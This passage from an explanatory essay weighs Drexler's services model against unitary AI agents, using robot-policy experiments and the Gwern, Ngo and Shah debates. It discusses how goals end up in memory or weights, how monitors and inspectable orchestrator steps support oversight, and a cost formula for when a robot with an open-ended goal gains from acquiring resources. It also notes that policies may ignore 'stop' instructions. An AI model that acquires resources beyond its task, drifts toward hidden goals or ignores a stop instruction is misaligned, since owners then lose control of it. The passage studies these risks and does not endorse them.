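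Policies did much better on tasks they had been fine-tuned for. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of each vision-language-action model for each task, using 100 demonstrations of that task. π0.5 averaged 84 percent on five tasks with a single research arm and 93.6 percent on five with a two-armed robot. Other results were far worse, and no model completed any task on a humanoid. This test did not include the agents and used different tasks, so the gap between 13 and 84 percent does not measure the gain from fine-tuning.

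π0.5 ranked last of the five specialised models on the single arm before fine-tuning and first afterwards, though the tasks and starting checkpoints also changed, which may explain part of the improvement. The results fit Drexler's expectation that focused versions of a general technology will do particular jobs well. They fit less well with the idea that broad physical competence needs its own kind of network, since two general agents with no robot training beat the specialised models on tasks that no one had prepared for.

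### Learning after release

A robot can learn from its own work by writing to its memory or by changing its weights. The kitchen wrapper writes to memory whenever it records a failed attempt, and the effect is immediate. The agents in *RoboColosseum* came close to carrying memory from one trial to the next. Their prompt included a warning that, when they finished or gave up, the program would ask what they wished they had known from the start. A developer could paste the answers into the next trial's prompt, and the system would improve without any change to its weights. Nguyen and colleagues don't describe doing this.

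Changes to the weights are less direct. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on recordings of earlier models at work, including episodes in which a person stepped in to correct a robot. Data from one model thus helps train the next, after engineers decide what to include. Ai and colleagues left out, for instance, all autonomous recordings from their tests of generalisation. No individual robot's weights change as a result of its own day's work, and a new version changes the weights of every robot that runs it. Ai and colleagues list direct learning on a new task, through coaching or reinforcement learning, as future work.

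Engineers may want to keep the weights fixed. In the discussion under Drexler's 2023 post, one commenter argued that a self-modifying system would fail acceptance testing, because a customer couldn't be sure the delivered product was still the one that passed. Another replied that self-modification was irrelevant, since an agent's advantage comes from keeping the whole situation in one context and basing its decisions on it. The systems described here fit both remarks, since their weights stay fixed in use and their contexts are getting longer.

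The company that retrains the models has lasting goals of its own, and some of these could shape the policy without anyone writing them down. The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes this point about Google Maps in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Google Maps suggests routes, but it also collects data on what users do, tests variations on them, and keeps what raises traffic and revenue. Gwern concludes that its designers made a tool and its commercial setting turned it into something like an agent, with a hidden reward.

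A robot maker could create a similar loop by accident if it released whichever version customers used most. A version that cleaned well but left small messes might be chosen, because owners would call on it more often. Each copy would still act on one instruction at a time, and the code would contain nothing about usage, but the habit of leaving messes would be in the weights. Drexler conceded something close to this in 2023, writing that goals such as self-preservation would still tend to emerge in AI systems as "evolutionary, system-level tropisms", meaning leanings that come from selection and not from any one system's aims. Ai and colleagues, who selected for quality and speed, report no such effect. The robot example shows only that looking for a goal in the prompt and the memory isn't enough.

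### Who sets the goal and who can end it

The arrangements differ in how long a goal lasts and in who controls it. All but the kitchen wrapper exist.

| System | Who sets the top-level goal | How long it lasts | Where it is stored | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with a human coach | The coach | As long as the coach keeps giving instructions | The coach's head, with the current step in the prompt | The coach |
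| π0.7 with its high-level policy | Whoever writes the task | Until someone stops the run, with jobs of up to about five minutes in the tests | Task text and list of past subtasks | Whoever runs the program |
| General agent in *RoboColosseum* | The evaluator | One trial, at most 30 model calls | Transcript | The agent, the limits or the evaluator |
| Retraining from one version to the next | The developer | Across versions | Choice of data, then the weights | The developer, by retraining |
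| Kitchen wrapper | The owner | Until the set time, or indefinitely if there is none | The memory m | Anyone who can edit m or stop the program |

The wrapper also changes some of π0.7's entries for Drexler's five assumptions.

| Assumption | π0.7 alone | π0.7 in the kitchen wrapper | General agent in *RoboColosseum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists as an individual | Partly | Partly, since several networks share one memory | Mostly yes, since one model chooses both steps and movements |
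| Learns from its own experience | No | A little, through the memory | A little, within one trial |
| Develops by modifying itself | No | No | No |
| Exists continuously | No | Yes, while the program runs | No, since it ends with the trial |
| Pursues goals in the world | No, by design | Yes, the owner's goal | Only the evaluator's task, for one trial |

The two entries that change to a clear "yes" matter most for the unitary-agent view, and neither required a change to the policy. The general agent scores higher on individuality than the kitchen system, but its goal ends sooner. Making its goal last longer would take little more than an open-ended instruction and a loop with no limit on calls.

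### Why critics expect services to become agents

Gwern's essay argues, partly on economic grounds, against the proposal that people could stay safe by using AI only as a tool that gives answers and leaves the actions to humans. Gwern writes that people want to be at their destination, not to have excellent directions. Human approval also slows things down. If a person accounts for a fraction f of the time each decision takes, improving the AI can speed up the whole process by at most a factor of 1/f. When f is one half, the process can at most double in speed. The owner therefore gains more by taking the person out as the AI gets better.

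Gwern also argues that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can imitate any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Another argument is that acting helps a system learn. If a researcher recorded random movements of a robot arm, almost none would end in a successful grip, so a system that learned only from that recording would have almost no successes to copy. An agent could try its best guess, learn from the result and improve.

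Robot policies support some of this. Coaching π0.7 takes a person's full attention for the whole job, and Ai and colleagues replaced the coach with a network as soon as they had enough of the coach's instructions to train it. The argument from learning fits less well. Gato and π0.7 learned from fixed recordings, which worked because the recordings came from skilled people and from specialist systems that had already done the trial and error. The resulting policies don't need to keep exploring. According to another reply to Gwern, agents are useful and will exist, but large networks trained on fixed data will still supply most of the intelligence. π0.7's high-level policy is a fair example, since it is a modest addition to a network trained on recordings.

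The economic argument also explains why owners would let a robot choose its steps better than it explains why they would let it choose its goals. An owner gains by no longer choosing each step, but gains nothing if the system chooses a different goal. Owners do gain from setting longer-lasting, vaguer goals, because they then give fewer instructions, and "keep the kitchen clean" is more convenient than forty requests. So the pressure that Gwern describes is probably towards standing goals that people set, at least at first.

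Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler several times, agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services would probably replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed humans at nearly everything. His main objection was that it is harder to ensure each service is safe on its own as services become more powerful, while weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He argued that combining them well takes an overseer with a broad understanding of the world, and that if the overseer has goals, it can use the services to pursue them.

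Rohin Shah, who had summarized Drexler's report, replied that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, and that a system with broad understanding can still do a narrow job, as in machine translation. He and Ngo came to see the question as whether long, open-ended work can be split into bounded parts without losing much. They disagreed about human control. Shah imagined an AI adviser doing most of the thinking while a human executive checked that its advice made sense, much as a driver follows a navigation app but won't turn down a closed road. Ngo thought this amounted to an AI running the company while a person stood ready to stop it.

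For robots, π0.7 suggests that jobs of a few minutes can be split well between an overseer and a policy. An overseer network that sees the list of past steps can direct a policy that sees only the overall task, the current step and a few seconds of video, and it does about as well as a human coach. Nobody has shown this for a day of housework or a week of building, where an early mistake may matter only much later. The overseer also needed very little power. It came from the same pretrained model and learned from instructions for a few jobs, and the harm it can do is limited by what the policy can do. Ngo's worry applies more strongly to the general agents in *RoboColosseum*, because their overseer is one of the most capable models in existence.

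Ngo and Shah also discussed whether a service with a time limit would try to acquire resources that it didn't need. Shah accepted that it would do so whenever this helped, and hoped that a short enough limit would leave no way to profit. A small calculation shows why the limit matters. Suppose the kitchen robot has T hours and can spend c of them getting better equipment, which makes it faster by a fraction g for the rest of the time. The detour pays off if

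(T − c)(1 + g) > T, which means T > c(1 + g)/g

If the detour takes one hour and brings a gain of 5 percent, it's worthwhile only for goals that last longer than 21 hours. A robot told to clean until ten tonight would lose by taking it, while one told to keep the kitchen clean, with no end date, would gain from it and from many other investments. The same wrapper and policy can therefore give an owner either a bounded service or a system with a motive to accumulate things, depending on whether the instruction includes an end time. This applies only if S plans well enough to find the opportunity, which it wouldn't if it were just a handful of rules.

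Wei Dai, commenting on Ngo's post, worried that many services that increase risk might arrive before services that reduce it, because they need only narrow technical skill. Services that reduce risk, such as giving sound advice on human values, seem to need broad general reasoning. Ngo accepted the point. Robotics may be a mild counterexample, because general models that can discuss a plan arrived before policies that can reliably carry one out.

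Other critics say that events have already gone against Drexler. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after his report on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), argues that he neglected foundation models, which are large networks trained once and then adapted to many uses. A commenter on the post held that AI was heading towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity instead of millions of separate ones. The first criticism is fair, and Drexler has largely admitted it. The second confuses the two questions that a generalist policy raises. ChatGPT is one competence used in a vast number of separate conversations, but that doesn't make it one entity with one aim.

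### Drexler's replies and the open agency

Drexler accepted that agents were possible. In a passage that EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes, he describes them as "a class of service-providing products" and denies that they are a necessary engine of progress. On this view, a network of services can produce a household robot with a standing goal on request, just as it can produce a translation. By 2023 he expected people to develop general agents anyway, and he warned that dangerous ones might emerge fairly easily.

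He also wrote that building a powerful unitary agent seems strictly riskier and more difficult than building an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents, which he calls an open agency. Such an organisation delegates in fairly stable patterns, with separate systems for roles such as proposing plans and criticising them. He expected the most versatile systems to interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and come to do much of what an aligned general agent would do, while giving people better ways to direct, monitor and upgrade them. He also thought their failures would be softer, because their goals would be spread out and bounded.

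One critic commenting on the 2023 post answered that other people will build unitary agents regardless, because these appeal to businesses and armies, and that defenders will therefore need unitary "guardian" agents that can react as fast. Another commenter doubted that armies want this, and thought officers would prefer a cheap swarm of drones to the cleverest robotic war dog. *RoboColosseum* offers little evidence about war, but it bears on Drexler's comparison because it tested something like both designs side by side, though its specialised models had no orchestrator above them. The unified agents did somewhat better on unfamiliar tasks, so the open design may have a disadvantage that its defenders need to justify by its safety.

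That justification depends largely on being able to read the goal. If the goal is a sentence in the kitchen robot's memory, the owner can check, change or delete it in a few seconds, and can tell whether it's gone. If training had put a goal into the weights, researchers would have to infer it from how the robot behaved when they moved cups and changed instructions, and retrain the network to remove it. Since tasks share weights, the retraining might damage other skills.

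The boundary between orchestrator and policy is useful for the same reason. In π0.7's system, each step is first written as a short instruction, such as "open the air fryer", which a person or a second program can inspect and block before the arm moves. A general agent that outputs joint positions has no such checkpoint. It writes a note with each motion, but the note is the agent's own account of its reasons, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the notes match what determined the motion.

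Text in the memory doesn't make the whole orchestrator readable, though. π0.7's high-level policy is a neural network, so an observer can see which instruction it gives but not why. If it had learned from its coach to close every cupboard, the extra instructions would appear in the list, but the habit behind them would be stored in the weights. Replacing the network with hand-written rules would solve this but remove most of the orchestrator's flexibility. This is a small version of Ngo's dilemma, since the orchestrators that are easiest to read are the least able to handle unplanned situations.

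Memory can drift as well. If a language model serves as U and condenses the memory every hour to save space, it might shorten "keep the kitchen clean until ten tonight" to "keep the kitchen clean". A designer can prevent this by splitting the memory into two parts,

m = (G, n)

where G is the owner's sentence and n is the system's notes, and by letting U write only to n. Then only the owner can change the stated goal. The notes can still mislead S, for example by recording a spill that isn't there, but they can't remove the closing time.

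If the robot finished a subtask every twenty seconds for fourteen hours, a person checking the list would also have 2,520 instructions to read. Gwern points out that the more people use and trust a system, the less they check its answers. Drexler replies that other AI systems should do the monitoring, which requires a checker that doesn't share the faults of the system it checks.

Finally, a readable goal controls only the instructions the orchestrator sends. As the experiments with changed instructions showed, a policy in a familiar scene may do its usual task even when told not to. If the robot's owner deleted the goal, or had the orchestrator send "stop cleaning", the policy might keep clearing the counter for as long as a program kept running it. A dependable off switch has to end the loop that calls the policy, because an instruction to stop is also an input to the policy, which may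 not act on it.
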